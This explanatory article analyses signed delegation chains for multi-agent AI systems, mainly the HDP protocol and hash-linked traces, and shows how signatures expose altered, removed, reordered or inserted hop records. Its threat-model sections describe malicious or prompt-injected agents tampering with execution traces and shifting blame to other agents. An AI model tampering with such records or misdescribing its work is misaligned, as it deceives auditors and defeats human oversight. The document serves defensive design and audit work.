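# Signed delegation chains among AI agents: detecting removed, reordered and inserted actions

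## What a delegation chain is and why its record needs protection

A delegation chain is the ordered sequence of handovers by which a task passes from a person through one or more AI agents. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that plans steps and calls tools, which are outside software such as databases and mail servers. Agents also pass parts of their work to other agents, so the program that calls a tool may be several handovers away from the person who requested the task. In a signed delegation chain, every handover leaves a record with a digital signature that covers both that record and the ones before it, so anyone with the right public keys can detect most later changes to the history.

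Most published designs for such chains date from 2026. They are preprints or individual Internet-Drafts, some of them written by vendors. Anyone may submit an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and submission does not imply the IETF's endorsement.

### From Alice's request to the mail server

Suppose Alice asks her company's assistant to get last quarter's sales report and email it to her team. Four agents handle the request. Each handover from one party to the next is called a hop.

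| Hop | Task passes from | Task passes to | What the receiving agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | planner | splits the task into steps |
| 2 | planner | data agent | queries the sales database |
| 3 | data agent | writer | drafts the report |
| 4 | writer | mail agent | sends the report |

The issuer is the assistant system that starts the chain by signing Alice's original authorization. A hop record is the signed entry that describes one hop. A verifier is whoever checks the chain, which could be the next agent, the mail server, Alice herself or an auditor months later. Real systems are often more complicated than a straight chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that delegation also branches and merges, and that the organisation that configures the agents has its own level of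 authority between the user's and the agents'.

### The accountability gap

Someone complains that the report went to an outside address and contained customers' names. An investigator checks the mail server's log, where the entry shows a time, a recipient and the mail agent's account, which was authorized to send mail. Nothing in the entry links the email to Alice or to the three agents between her and the mail agent.

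Surapani and colleagues describe an attribution gap, in which a call passes every formal check but nobody can connect it to a task that a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without credentials, because it looks legitimate. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a vendor's preprint on the Human Delegation Provenance protocol for signed chains, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) both describe the same problem as an accountability gap. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically, at the third or fourth hop, which human authorized which agent to do what.

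Even with all the logs together, an investigator cannot always tell which delegation an action belongs to. Suppose Bob, in another department, asked the same agents for a customer list at the same moment. The database log now contains two queries from the data agent, one for regional totals and one for names and addresses. The second may have served Bob, or both may have served Alice because the planner misread her request. The log entries are identical either way. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove more generally that if the logged attributes do not encode which delegation an event belongs to, at least two different assignments of events to delegations fit the same log. The proof is short, and the result is close to true by definition. (The paper's six-event example contains a slip, since the two assignments it contrasts pick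 out the same three events, but the proof does not depend on it.) Trace identifiers, which engineers use to follow one request through many programs, do not reliably identify the delegation either. A single delegation can produce several unconnected traces, for instance when an agent retries a failed step, and a single trace can contain actions under different delegations. Mishra and Sharad, who work for the log-analysis company Splunk, conclude that software must attach the delegation to each action when it happens.

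Better logging solves part of the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every exchange between agents with the caller's identity, the task description, the authorization token, the time and the outcome. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, adds who planned the action and under whose authority, and warns that a well-formed audit log can still obscure who acted for whom. But even a full entry is only as trustworthy as the party that keeps it. If one company runs the data agent and another runs the mail agent, each can edit its own log before showing it to the other. One of the design cases in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is a dispute between two organisations over whether an action was authorized, where a neutral third party has to check the record without trusting either of them.

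The figures on how common the gap is in practice come from industry surveys, so they are uncertain. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, but caution that this holds only if the sample is representative. Otsuka and colleagues cite a Gravitee survey in which 24.4% reported full visibility into communication between agents and 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys (passwords for programs). When several agents share a key, the account name in a log does not identify even the last agent in the chain.

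### What someone might gain by changing the record

In the leaked report example, the operator of the data agent could shift suspicion to the writer by altering the record of hop 2, so that a query for names and addresses becomes a query for regional totals. The writer's operator could remove hop 3, which would make it appear that the data agent handed its results straight to the mail agent. The same operator could instead move hop 3 before the database query, so that the writer seems never to have had the customer list. An attacker who tricked the mail agent into sending the file could insert a hop in which the planner asks for delivery to the outside address, making the leak look authorized by Alice.

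None of these edits undoes the sending of the email. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) makes the same point about forged and shortened paths in general. The forger benefits because the investigation settles on the wrong operator, so the wrong company may lose its access while the responsible one keeps working.

An agent can also gain by tampering with the history while the task is still running, because later agents read and act on it. If the writer receives the data agent's results without the note that the figures are provisional, it will present them as final. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) include this trace tampering, in which an agent modifies, drops or adds entries in the list of completed work, among the ways to make a group of agents return a wrong answer. They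 add that a careful attacker would have a harmless agent deliver that answer, so that a simple search for the source leads to the wrong agent. In their experiments on agents without a protected record, a single malicious agent caused up to 100% of tasks to fail, depending on the attack.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Signed chains use standard cryptography. A signer generates a key pair. The private key is essentially a very large random number that the signer keeps secret. The signer computes the public key from the private key and can share the public key with anyone, because nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation.

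To sign a message m, the signer's software uses the private key sk to compute a short string, the signature σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone can check the signature by computing Vrfy(pk, m, σ) from the public key pk, the message and the signature, which gives 1 if the three match and 0 if they do not. Changing even one character of the message makes the result 0. *Digital Signatures*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that a valid signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information has not changed since. NIST's formal standard, the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who produced it. An ordinary log entry does not provide this evidence, because whoever keeps the log could have written it.

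All of this depends on signatures being unforgeable. The usual definition assumes that an attacker knows the public key and can obtain valid signatures on as many messages of their choosing as they like. Even then, the attacker must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. This assumption about the attacker suits agents well, since anyone who can send an agent tasks can get it to sign records about those tasks.

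A signature shows only which key was used to sign, so somebody has to establish that a given public key belongs to the data agent and not to an impostor. Laws and colleagues assume a public repository that correctly links keys to identities. Liu and Yu assume a registry with controlled admission, and note that if attackers could enrol themselves, a verifier could not tell them from legitimate operators.

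The other tool is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line hop record or a whole database. NIST requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, and infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same hash. The second property is called collision resistance. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than hashes.

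Collision resistance lets a short hash stand in for a long record. Laws and colleagues, for example, have each agent sign the hash of its message rather than the message. If an attacker could find two hop records with the same hash, say one that sends the report to Alice's team and one that sends it to a competitor, an agent's signature on the harmless record would also be valid for the other.

### The same data, the same bytes

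Signatures and hashes depend on a record's exact bytes, so rewriting a record without changing its meaning can invalidate its signature. Agents usually exchange records as JSON, a text format made of named fields, which allows the same content to be written in many ways. For example, `{"hop": 2, "agent": "data"}` and `{"agent":"data","hop":2}` have the same fields and values, but their bytes differ in order and spacing. If the data agent signs one and the writer's software stores the other, the signature check fails although nobody tampered with anything.

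Signer and verifier therefore need a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each piece of data exactly one sequence of bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a widely cited one, published in the IETF's document series for information, not as a standard. It removes white space between elements, sorts the fields of each object by name and writes every number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It forbids duplicate field names within an object. It keeps the order of items in a list, which is essential for a delegation chain because if the encoding sorted the hops, two histories with the same hops in a different order would yield the same bytes.

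Unicode, the standard character set, can represent the é in "José" as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The scheme of Rundgren and colleagues does not merge the two, so every program along the way has to pass text on unchanged. Both sides also have to use the same rule for writing JSON. Dalugoda's protocol adopts Rundgren and colleagues' scheme, whereas Liu and Yu's prototype uses its own fixed rule, which they say does not fully implement the scheme.

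### Four attackers

How much a signed chain protects depends on who is trying to change it, and above all on which private keys that person holds.

An outsider who sees the records, on the network or in a stored log, holds none of the keys. Dalugoda's format signs records without encrypting them, so an outsider can read everything in them. The outsider can also copy a chain and present it again later, or change it and send it on in the hope that nobody checks.

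An agent that relays the records is better placed to tamper with them. The writer receives the records of hops 1 and 2 and is supposed to forward them intact with its own, but it could drop, edit or reorder them first. It also has a legitimate key, so it can sign its own record whether or not the record is true. Laws and colleagues build their attacks around such an agent, assuming that it cannot forge other agents' messages and that malicious agents do not work together. The agent may have been hostile from the start, or it may be an honest agent compromised by prompt injection, in which the language model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page as if they came from its user.

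A thief with an agent's key can sign in that agent's name from anywhere, even if the agent itself behaves correctly. The key often belongs to the service that hosts the agent, and the language model never handles it. Liu and Yu compare their designs on the theft of one key. If thieves hold the keys at both ends of a hop, none of the designs Liu and Yu examine detects the forgery.

The holder of the issuer's key is the most powerful of the four, and may be a thief or the company that runs the issuer and wants to change the record. The holder can sign an authorization that Alice never gave. Dalugoda excludes this case from the threat model and treats it as a matter of operational security. That is a large exclusion, because in version 0.1 of the protocol the issuer's key signs every hop as well as Alice's authorization.

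### Detecting a change and preventing it

A signature does not prevent changes to a record. The writer can still delete a line and forward the rest, but a verifier who checks the altered record gets 0, where an untouched record gives 1. Records with this property are called tamper-evident, and for most edits a signed chain offers no other protection.

Detection can still prevent harm if it comes early enough. In the usage that Dalugoda describes, the last agent in the chain verifies all the records before it acts, so the mail agent would refuse to send a report whose history fails the check. If nobody verifies the records until a month later, the report will already have been sent. The auditor can then learn from the failed check that somebody changed the history, but needs another copy to recover the original.

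An attacker who destroys the entire chain leaves no broken signature to detect, so the loss is noticeable only where a rule forbids actions without a chain. A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the signed statement is true. If a hidden instruction leads the writer to attach a customer list and describe its work as formatting, the hop record still verifies, a limit that Dalugoda acknowledges.

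## How each signature comes to cover all earlier hops

Each new signature has to cover the earlier hop records as well as the signer's own. If each agent signed only its own record, somebody could delete a record and the signatures on the others would still be valid. With direct coverage, the signer signs all the earlier records along with the new one. With hash links, the signer puts a hash of the previous record into the new record and signs only the new record.

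Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, an individual Internet-Draft from March 2026, uses direct coverage. Helixar is the company behind Dalugoda's preprint on the same protocol. The 6 October 2026 revision of *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) changed the protocol's purpose and checking procedure but kept the token's structure and the data that goes into each signature.

### Alice's authorization as a token

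An HDP token is a JSON object with six parts. When Alice asks for the sales report, the issuer fills in five of them, for example like this:

```
{
  "hdp": "0.1",
  "header": {
    "token_id": "7d0c...", "session_id": "sess-alice-81",
    "issued_at": 1791200000000, "expires_at": 1791286400000,
    "version": "0.1"
  },
  "principal": { "id": "usr-417", "id_type": "opaque" },
  "scope": {
    "intent": "Get last quarter's sales report and email it to my team.",
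    "authorized_tools": ["database_read", "mail_send"],
    "data_classification": "internal",
    "network_egress": true, "persistence": false,
    "max_hops": 4
  },
  "chain": []
}
```

The header identifies the token and the session, and gives times in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The principal is the person who authorized the task. An opaque identifier such as `usr-417` means something only to the application that assigned it, so other companies' agents do not learn Alice's name. The scope gives her request in plain language, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the agents may send data over the network or store anything. The list of tools and the maximum number of hops are optional. The chain is an empty list to which the hop records will be added.

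The issuer then turns this object into bytes with the canonical encoding of Rundgren and colleagues and signs the bytes with Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. If C stands for the canonical encoding and sk for the issuer's private key, the root signature is

σ₀ = Sign(sk, C({hdp, header, principal, scope, chain: []})).

The issuer puts σ₀ into the sixth part of the token, `signature`, along with the name of the key and of the algorithm.

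### The first three hops

The planner receives the token, splits the task and adds hop 1. The data agent adds hop 2, whose record looks like this before signing:

```
{
  "seq": 2,
  "agent_id": "data-agent",
  "agent_type": "sub-agent",
  "timestamp": 1791200060000,
  "action_summary": "Query last quarter's sales totals by region.",
  "parent_hop": 1
}
```

`seq` is the hop's position in the chain, and `parent_hop` is the number of the hop that led to it, with 0 standing for Alice's own authorization. A token can therefore describe a task that branches. If the planner had also asked a calendar agent for the date of the team meeting, both agents' records would have a `parent_hop` of 1. Each record has only one parent field, so if the writer combined results from two agents, the second could appear only in the record's free-text summary.

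Next comes the signature. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the records of the planner, the data agent and the writer without their signatures, and let h₁* and h₂* be the first two records with their signatures added. The signer builds a JSON list for each hop:

```
P₁ = [σ₀, h₁]
P₂ = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂]
P₃ = [σ₀, h₁*, h₂*, h₃]
```

The signature on hop n is σₙ = Sign(sk, C(Pₙ)), where Pₙ is a list containing the root signature, the n − 1 earlier records with their signatures, and the new record without one. The new record is unsigned because its signature is computed from this list. A verifier must rebuild exactly the same list. A verifier that stripped the signatures from all the records would rebuild the list for hop 1 correctly but reject every honest hop after it.

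The writer's signature σ₃ therefore covers the full text of hops 1 and 2. If someone later changes "totals by region" to "names and addresses" in the data agent's record, the verifier's version of P₃ contains bytes that the writer never signed, and the check returns 0.

The hop signatures cover Alice's authorization less directly, because the lists contain σ₀ but not her request. If somebody edits the request and leaves σ₀ unchanged, all the hop signatures still pass and only the root signature check fails. A verifier who skips that check can't rely on anything in the scope.

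Helixar's March draft is inconsistent about who signs. In its signing procedure, the agent that adds a hop signs with its own private key, but the verification procedure checks every hop with the issuer's public key. Signatures made with an agent's own key would therefore always fail verification. Dalugoda's August revision uses the issuer's key for every hop.

### Seven verification steps

In the March version, the verifier goes through seven steps and stops at the first failure:

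1. The `hdp` field must contain a known version, which so far means 0.1.
2. The expiry time must be later than the current time.
3. The verifier removes the `signature` part, encodes the rest of the token and checks the root signature with the issuer's public key.
4. The hop numbers must run 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps or repeats.
5. For each hop, the verifier rebuilds the signed list and checks the hop signature with the issuer's public key. A hop without a signature fails.
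6. If the scope sets a maximum number of hops, the chain must not be longer.
7. The session identifier in the header must match the session that the verifier is working in.

An application can add an eighth step that checks a credential showing that the principal is human. The first seven steps run offline and need only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock.

Step 3 does not match the way the issuer signs. The root signature covers a token whose chain is empty, but the chain contains several hop records when the mail agent verifies it. If the verifier removes only the signature and encodes everything else, the encoded bytes include the hop records and the root signature check fails. A verifier that follows the March draft literally therefore rejects every token with at least one hop, even if no one tampered with it.

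A programmer would probably notice this in the first test, but the two obvious fixes are incompatible. The verifier could reset the chain to an empty list before encoding the token, or it could omit the `chain` field. These produce different bytes, so a token signed under one rule fails under the other. Dalugoda corrected the text in the revision of 3 August, which tells the verifier to reset the chain to an empty list, matching the original signing procedure.

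Helixar's code seems to avoid the problem. Pkg Stats' *@helixar_ai/hdp*, a copy of the README for version 0.1.2 of the TypeScript package, describes the root signature as covering the header, principal and scope. In its example, the program issues a token, adds two hops and successfully verifies the result, which it could not do if the code followed step 3 literally. The README does not say which of the two repairs the code uses. According to Dalugoda, the code implements the revision between the August and October ones, so it should follow the corrected rule.

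### Verification as an audit

The October revision has only five steps, which check the version, the root signature, the order of the hops, the hop signatures and the length of the chain. It drops the expiry and session checks because Dalugoda now treats the token purely as a record for auditors. Services may not grant or refuse a request because of a token, even if it is missing or fails verification.

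This changes how Alice's report would be handled. In the March preprint, Dalugoda recommended that every agent verify the token on receipt. Under the October rules, the mail agent could not use a broken history as grounds for refusing to send the report, and the company would learn of the tampering only from an audit. Dalugoda reasons that any check that can block a request is in effect a second access control system, which gives attackers another target and whose refusals can confuse the first system.

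With this change, the result no longer depends on when an auditor checks the record, so a record that verifies today will also verify in five years, as long as the auditor still has the issuer's public key. The check on hop order is also stricter than in March. Each hop's `parent_hop` must refer to Alice's authorization or an earlier hop, and no hop may have an earlier timestamp than the hop before it.

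### Linking each message to the one before

Laws and colleagues use hash links in their protocol, the Verified Execution Trace. Here Alice and the agents all have keys of their own, and whoever hands over the task signs a message about the handover. Each message has ten fields, which are the task identifier, the time, the step number, the deadline, the sender, the receiver, the work completed in this step, the remaining work, the list of agents allowed to take part, and the hash of the previous message. Alice's task produces five messages:

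```
m₀ = (ID, ts₀, 0, D, Alice,      planner,    ∅,       Q,     P, ∅)
m₁ = (ID, ts₁, 1, D, planner,    data agent, plan,    rest₁, P, H(m₀))
m₂ = (ID, ts₂, 2, D, data agent, writer,     figures, rest₂, P, H(m₁))
m₃ = (ID, ts₃, 3, D, writer,     mail agent, draft,   rest₃, P, H(m₂))
m₄ = (ID, ts₄, 4, D, mail agent, Alice,      result,  ∅,     P, H(m₃))
```

Q is Alice's request, D the deadline, P the list of allowed agents, H the hash function and ∅ an empty field. The numbering starts at 0, so m₀ describes hop 1, m₃ describes hop 4, and m₄ returns the result to Alice. Each sender signs the hash of its message, σᵢ = Sign(skᵢ, H(mᵢ)), where skᵢ is that sender's private key. It then adds the message and the signature to the trace and sends the entire trace to the next agent. The messages contain the work itself, such as the sales figures and the draft, whereas an HDP hop record contains only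 a summary.

The writer signs only m₃, but m₃ contains the hash of m₂, which contains the hash of m₁, which contains the hash of m₀. Suppose an attacker replaces m₁ with a different message m₁′. Because H is collision resistant, H(m₁′) differs from the hash in m₂, and a verifier who recomputes it sees the mismatch. The attacker could write H(m₁′) into m₂, but this would invalidate the data agent's signature and make the hash in m₃ wrong. Correcting the hash in each later message creates the same problem in the next, up to the last message, which the attacker can't alter without invalidating its signature.

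The same argument works for a chain of any length. Suppose two traces end in the same message and every link in both is correct. The last message contains one hash, so the message just before it has the same hash in both traces. Either those two messages are identical, or somebody has found a collision. If they are identical, the argument applies again one step earlier, and so on back to Alice's request. Two different histories can therefore end in the same message only if somebody has found a collision.

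Laws and colleagues prove a related theorem about which traces an attacker can get an auditor to accept. They count an accepted trace as a violation if it contains a message under an honest agent's key that the agent never signed, or if an honest agent's message follows a different message from the one whose hash it included. Producing such a trace requires forging a signature or finding a hash collision, so an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of success. The theorem applies to messages from honest agents and does not restrict what a dishonest agent writes in its own message.

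In HDP, each later signature covers a list that includes the earlier signatures, whereas H(mᵢ₋₁) covers the earlier message but not its signature. The usual definition of unforgeability does not rule out a second valid signature on the same message, so an attacker might be able to replace a signature without breaking a link. The history would stay the same, but two copies of the trace could differ in their bytes, which matters to anyone who identifies a trace by its hash.

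Hash links also suit tasks that branch and merge. In an extension of the protocol, each message contains the sender and hash of every message it builds on, so a writer that combines results from two agents can refer to both. HDP's single `parent_hop` does not allow this.

### Checking the sender or the whole trace

With hash links, the mail agent can verify the writer's signature from m₃ alone. Laws and colleagues therefore let agents choose between two levels of checking. Under sender verification, an agent checks the signature of the agent that handed it the task. Under full-trace verification, it checks every signature and every link back to the user's request. At both levels, the agent verifies the user's signature on m₀, confirms that the identifier, the deadline and the list of allowed agents have not changed since, and rejects a step it has already accepted.

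Sender verification misses changes to the messages between Alice's and the latest sender's. Suppose the writer replaces the figures in the data agent's message m₂, puts the hash of the altered message into m₃ and signs m₃ with its own key. The mail agent finds valid signatures from the writer and from Alice and continues with false figures. If it had checked the whole trace, it would have found that the data agent's signature does not match the altered m₂. Under sender verification, the change is detected only if somebody passes the completed trace to an auditor, who checks all signatures and links once.

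With the full check, the total number of signature checks grows with the square of the chain's length. If every recipient checks the whole trace, a task with ten messages takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 signature checks, and one with a hundred takes 5,050. Sender verification takes about 20 and 200, counting the repeated check of Alice's signature. At 0.1 milliseconds per check, Dalugoda's upper figure for Ed25519, the 55 checks take under 6 milliseconds over the whole task. A single call to a language model often takes seconds, so there is little reason to skip the full check in short chains.

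HDP has no equivalent of sender verification, because checking even the last hop's signature requires all the earlier records. That signature covers all of those records, so if the issuer checked the existing chain before signing each new hop, the root signature and the last hop signature are in principle enough to detect later changes. The other hop signatures are useful if the issuer didn't check. An agent could then submit an altered chain with its new hop, and the issuer would produce a valid last signature over a false history. Checking the earlier hops' signatures would reveal the alteration.

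### The cost of each form

Suppose that every hop record takes 600 bytes, including its signature. With direct coverage, the verifier hashes about 600 bytes for hop 1, 1,200 for hop 2 and 600n for hop n. For the whole chain this makes 600 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 300n(n + 1) bytes, or 33 KB for 10 hops and about 3 MB for 100. With hash links the verifier hashes each record once, so the total is about 600n bytes. If every agent along the way verifies the whole chain it receives, both totals grow faster:

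| Data hashed, at 600 bytes a hop | 10 hops | 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct coverage, one check at the end | 33 KB | 3 MB |
| Hash links, one check at the end | 6 KB | 60 KB |
| Direct coverage, full check at every hop | 132 KB | 103 MB |
| Hash links, full check at every hop | 33 KB | 3 MB |

These amounts are small for a modern computer. Dalugoda puts full verification of a 10-hop HDP chain at under 2 milliseconds and the token size at about 4 to 8 KB. The preprint reports no measurements for either number, so both are best read as estimates, but they are plausible. Eleven signature checks at up to 0.1 milliseconds each take at most 1.1 milliseconds, which leaves some time for encoding and hashing, and 4 to 8 KB for ten hops is 400 to 800 bytes per hop.

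By the same estimate, checking the signatures on 100 hops takes about 10 milliseconds. Hashing 3 MB adds about 6 milliseconds at a realistic speed of 500 MB per second. Direct coverage becomes slow only in much longer chains. At 1,000 hops, the verifier would spend 0.6 seconds hashing 300 MB and 0.1 seconds checking signatures. Network delays probably slow HDP more, because agents have to send each new hop to the issuer for signing.

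The amount of hashing also depends on what the records contain. HDP's summaries are short, but the messages in Laws and colleagues' scheme include the agents' results. If the data agent returned a 1 MB table, the verifier would have to hash that table again for every later hop with direct coverage, but only once with hash links.

In either form, the earlier records still have to travel with the task or be available somewhere, because nobody can reconstruct them from their hashes. For HDP, size could become a problem before speed does. The token normally travels in a web request header, in a text encoding that makes it a third longer, so a token of 4 to 8 KB grows to roughly 5 to 11 KB. Many web servers reject headers longer than about 8 KB by default. Helixar's draft therefore also allows agents to store the token on a server and send only a reference to it.

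Keeping a full copy of the token after every hop makes storage grow with the square of the chain's length. To avoid this, Dalugoda added an optional storage format to the October revision, in which each entry contains one new hop and the SHA-256 hash of the complete token before it. A hundred hops then take up about 60 KB instead of 3 MB. The format does not reduce the work of verification, because the hop signatures still cover all earlier hops directly, and an auditor has to rebuild the complete token to check them.

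An audit can also extend to other chains when an action uses something delegated under another task. In Dalugoda's example, every chain has five hops and an action draws on k other tasks, so the auditor has to examine about 5 × (1 + k) hops. If the writer had used material from three other tasks, checking its one action would involve about 20 hops.

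## What happens when a hop is altered, removed, moved or inserted

Suppose an attacker obtains the finished HDP token for Alice's sales report, which contains all four hop records, and wants to change the history before an auditor sees it. The attacker has no signing key and cannot get the issuer to sign anything, but can edit the file freely and copy records from other tokens. The five edits below do not change Alice's authorization, so the root signature still passes if the verifier follows the corrected rule. The edited token must then pass the check on the hop numbers, followed by the check on the hop signatures.

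### Five edits to Alice's chain

The attacker could alter the summary in hop 2, changing a query for sales totals by region into one for names and addresses. The hop numbers still run from 1 to 4, and the signature on hop 1 passes because its list has not changed. The verifier then rebuilds the list for hop 2 as [σ₀, h₁*, h₂′], where h₂′ is the altered record. The issuer computed σ₂ from the original record, so the check returns 0 and verification stops. Hops 3 and 4 would fail too, since their lists also contain the altered record.

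If the attacker removes hop 2 instead, the remaining records are numbered 1, 3 and 4, and the number check fails at the second record. The attacker can renumber the last two records as 2 and 3. Under the October rules, the attacker must also correct the writer's `parent_hop`, which would otherwise point to the writer's own record. The number check then passes, but the signature check on the writer's record fails. The issuer computed σ₃ from [σ₀, h₁*, h₂*, h₃], whereas the verifier rebuilds [σ₀, h₁*, h₃′], where h₃′ is the renumbered record. The new number alone invalidates σ₃, because the number is part of the signed record. Even in a format without hop numbers, the signature check would fail because the data agent's record is missing from the list.

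Swapping hops 2 and 3 gives the order 1, 3, 2, 4, which fails the number check. If the attacker renumbers the records, the writer's record comes second and its signature fails for the same reasons as after the removal. The swap also leaves the data agent's record with an earlier timestamp than the record before it, which the October rules forbid. The attacker can change the timestamp, but the issuer's signature covers it too, so the signature check would fail.

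To make the leak look authorized, the attacker could insert an invented hop, in which the planner asks for delivery to an outside address, before the mail agent's record. The numbers now run 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. Even if the attacker renumbers the mail agent's record as 5, the verifier finds no valid signature on the invented record. A signature copied from another hop doesn't help, because it belongs to a different list. The chain also exceeds the four hops that Alice's authorization allows, but the verifier checks signatures before length.

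A genuine record from another chain is harder to spot by eye. In the separate token for Bob's request, hop 2 is the data agent's validly signed query for customer names and addresses. The attacker replaces Alice's hop 2 with this record. Both records have the number 2 and the parent 1, and the timestamps may also fit because the two tasks ran at the same moment. But the issuer computed the record's signature from a list that begins with Bob's root signature and Bob's hop 1. The verifier uses Alice's root signature and hop 1 instead, so the check returns 0.

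The table shows which check fails first for each edit. The last column applies to the hash-linked traces of Laws and colleagues, where the auditor checks all signatures before checking any links.

| Edit | HDP, original numbers | HDP, after renumbering | Hash links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the data agent's record | signature on the altered record | numbers already correct | signature on the altered message |
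| Remove the data agent's record | hop numbers (1, 3, 4) | signature on the writer's record | hash in the writer's message |
| Swap the data agent's and writer's records | hop numbers (1, 3, 2, 4) | signature on the writer's record | hash in the writer's message |
| Insert an invented record before the mail agent's | hop numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, 4) | signature on the invented record | signature on the invented message |
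| Replace the data agent's record with Bob's | signature on Bob's record | numbers already correct | hash in Bob's message |

Removing, swapping or transplanting records does not cause a signature check to fail, because each remaining message is exactly what its sender signed. In a hash-linked chain, the auditor detects these edits by comparing hashes. Renumbering the records would also invalidate their signatures, since the step number is part of the signed message. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), whose design for controlling agents' use of tools includes a hash-linked ledger, gives the same analysis of changed, deleted and reordered entries.

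### Why separate signatures are not enough

Suppose each signature covers only its own record, so that sᵢ = Sign(sk, C(hᵢ)). If an attacker removes hop 2, the verifier checks s₁, s₃ and s₄ against h₁, h₃ and h₄, and all three pass because those records are unchanged. Liu and Yu compare six designs. One works this way, and it accepts a path from which an attacker has removed a middle record. Another puts a hash of the previous record into each new one but signs nothing. It accepts every edit in the comparison because anyone can recompute the hashes after an edit.

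If each signed record included its number, the verifier would notice the gap between 1 and 3, and the attacker could not renumber the writer's record without invalidating s₃. A task identifier in every record would expose Bob's record in Alice's chain. HDP's hop records contain no such identifier, so if each hop were signed separately, Bob's hop 2 would pass verification. The separately signed design in Liu and Yu's comparison does reject transplanted records, so the outcome seems to depend on which fields the signature covers.

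But numbers and identifiers cannot distinguish two records that an agent signed for the same step of the same task. Suppose the data agent's query for totals by region fails, and the agent tries again with a query for names and addresses. The agent signs a record of each attempt, and both records carry the number 2 and Alice's task identifier. The writer worked from the result of the second attempt, but an attacker can replace the record of that attempt with the record of the first. Every signature, number and identifier is still correct, but the chain falsely shows the writer working from the first attempt and omits the query that led to the leak. A chained signature on hop 3 would cover the full text of the second record, so verification would fail if the first were put in its place.

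### The exact guarantee

An attacker without a key or access to a signing service can present only prefixes of chains that the issuer signed, whichever of the five edits they try. Any token that verifies consists of an authorization signed by the issuer and the first k hop records that the issuer signed after it, complete and in their original order. For Alice's task, k ranges from 0 to 4.

The guarantee therefore does not prevent an attacker from removing the last hop. Every remaining signature still passes after that removal, so the claim in Helixar's draft that removing any hop makes a signature check fail is too strong.

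The proof starts by supposing that a token verifies but is not a prefix of any real chain. If the issuer never signed the token's authorization, the root signature is a forgery. Otherwise, go through the hops in order and look for the first one, at position n, for which the verifier rebuilds a list that the issuer never signed:

P′ₙ = [σ₀, h₁*, …, hₙ₋₁*, hₙ′]

The verifier accepted a signature on this list, so the attacker has produced a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. The chance of this is negligible if the signature scheme is unforgeable. If no such position exists, the issuer signed every list, including the last. The last list contains all the records in order, so the token is a prefix of a real chain, which contradicts the assumption.

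This also explains why only the first hop that differs from the original matters. An attacker who alters hop 2 and wants to keep the whole chain needs new signatures for hops 2, 3 and 4. If the attacker drops hops 3 and 4, only hop 2 needs a new signature, but the attacker would still have to forge it.

The argument holds even if the attacker can watch any number of genuine tasks or choose what Alice asks for, because under the usual definition of unforgeability the attacker can already get signatures on messages of their choice. Anyone who could produce a false token could also forge a signature, by picking out the first list in the token that the issuer never signed. The chance of faking a chain is therefore no greater than the chance of forging one signature.

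The proof also relies on two properties of the signed data. First, an authorization and a hop list must never produce the same bytes, because the issuer signs both with one key. In HDP they cannot, because an authorization is a JSON object and starts with a curly bracket, while a hop list starts with a square one. Second, one root signature must not be valid for two authorizations, because the hop lists contain Alice's root signature and not her authorization. HDP uses Ed25519 signatures, and Brendel, Cremers and colleagues prove in *The Provable Security of Ed25519* that such a signature identifies a single message, provided that verifiers reject a few weak public keys. Normal key generation never produces those keys.

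### Altered signatures on unaltered records

HDP's lists contain earlier signatures as well as earlier records, so it matters whether the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable. Ordinary unforgeability still allows a second valid signature on a message that the signer has already signed, which strong unforgeability rules out.

An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number S. To check it, the verifier multiplies a fixed point B by S and compares the result with a value that depends on R, the public key and the message. Multiplying B by L, a known prime slightly above 2²⁵², gives the curve's zero point, so S and S + L give the same result. An attacker without the private key can therefore add L to S and get different bytes that satisfy the same equation.

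The IETF's Ed25519 specification prevents altered signatures from being accepted by requiring verifiers to reject any signature whose integer S is not smaller than L, the order of the group used for signing. Brendel and colleagues prove that Ed25519 is strongly unforgeable with this check. They also point out that the original Ed25519 paper describes the check, but the original code omits it and accepts altered signatures.

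Suppose an attacker adds L to the number in σ₂ of Alice's finished token, and the verifier omits the check. The signature on hop 2 still passes, but the signature on hop 3 fails because the list for hop 3 now contains the altered σ₂. Later signatures protect every signature in a token except the last. Ordinary unforgeability, which is all Dalugoda's analysis relies on, is therefore enough to protect the order and content of the hops. Strong unforgeability also prevents the attacker from changing the last signature, which extends the guarantee to every byte of the token.

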